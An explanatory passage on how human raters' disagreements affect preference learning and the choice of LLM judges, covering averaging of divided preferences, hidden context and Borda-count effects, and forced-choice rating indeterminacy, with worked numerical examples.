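Human raters can give the same patch different ratings without anyone making an error. Suppose half of the raters want short error messages and half want detailed ones. A patch with short messages gets 9 from one half and 1 from the other, for an average of 5. A patch with medium-length messages that everyone rates 6 has a higher average, although it is nobody's favorite. That may be a sensible compromise if everyone must use the same program, but if users could choose their own setting, training on the average would discard the versions they like best.

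Asking the reviewers again helps separate such preferences from noise. If each reviewer gives nearly the same rating a month later, the disagreement between them isn't random, though it could still come from a lasting misunderstanding. When the developer knows the reasons for the disagreement, they can pool ratings within each group of reviewers, as in Bernardo's example with doses and ethnic groups.

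Often the data don't record why raters disagree, a problem that Siththaranjan and colleagues called hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They showed that ordinary preference learning combines conflicting preferences in the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while 40% prefer B to C and C to A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%, so B gets the higher reward even though most raters prefer A to B. Without C in the comparisons, A would win. They instead learned a distribution of scores for each response, to distinguish a response that divides people from one that everybody finds average.

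*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) distinguishes three causes of variation in human ratings: different interpretations of the task, lapses of attention, and instructions that force a rater who finds several options acceptable to choose only one.

Forced choices can hide what raters think. Suppose 100 people judge whether a comment is toxic, and 30 answer "yes". The other 70 may all consider "no" the only reasonable answer, or 50 of them may find both answers reasonable and choose "no" because they have to pick one. In the second case, 80 people would accept "yes" as an answer. The recorded ratings are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them can't distinguish the two.

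This also affects the choice of an AI judge, because judges may resolve the ambiguity differently from people. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of the work, reports experiments on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges selected for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using ratings in which people could mark every option they found reasonable. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item with a "maybe" option for people who accept both answers was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.
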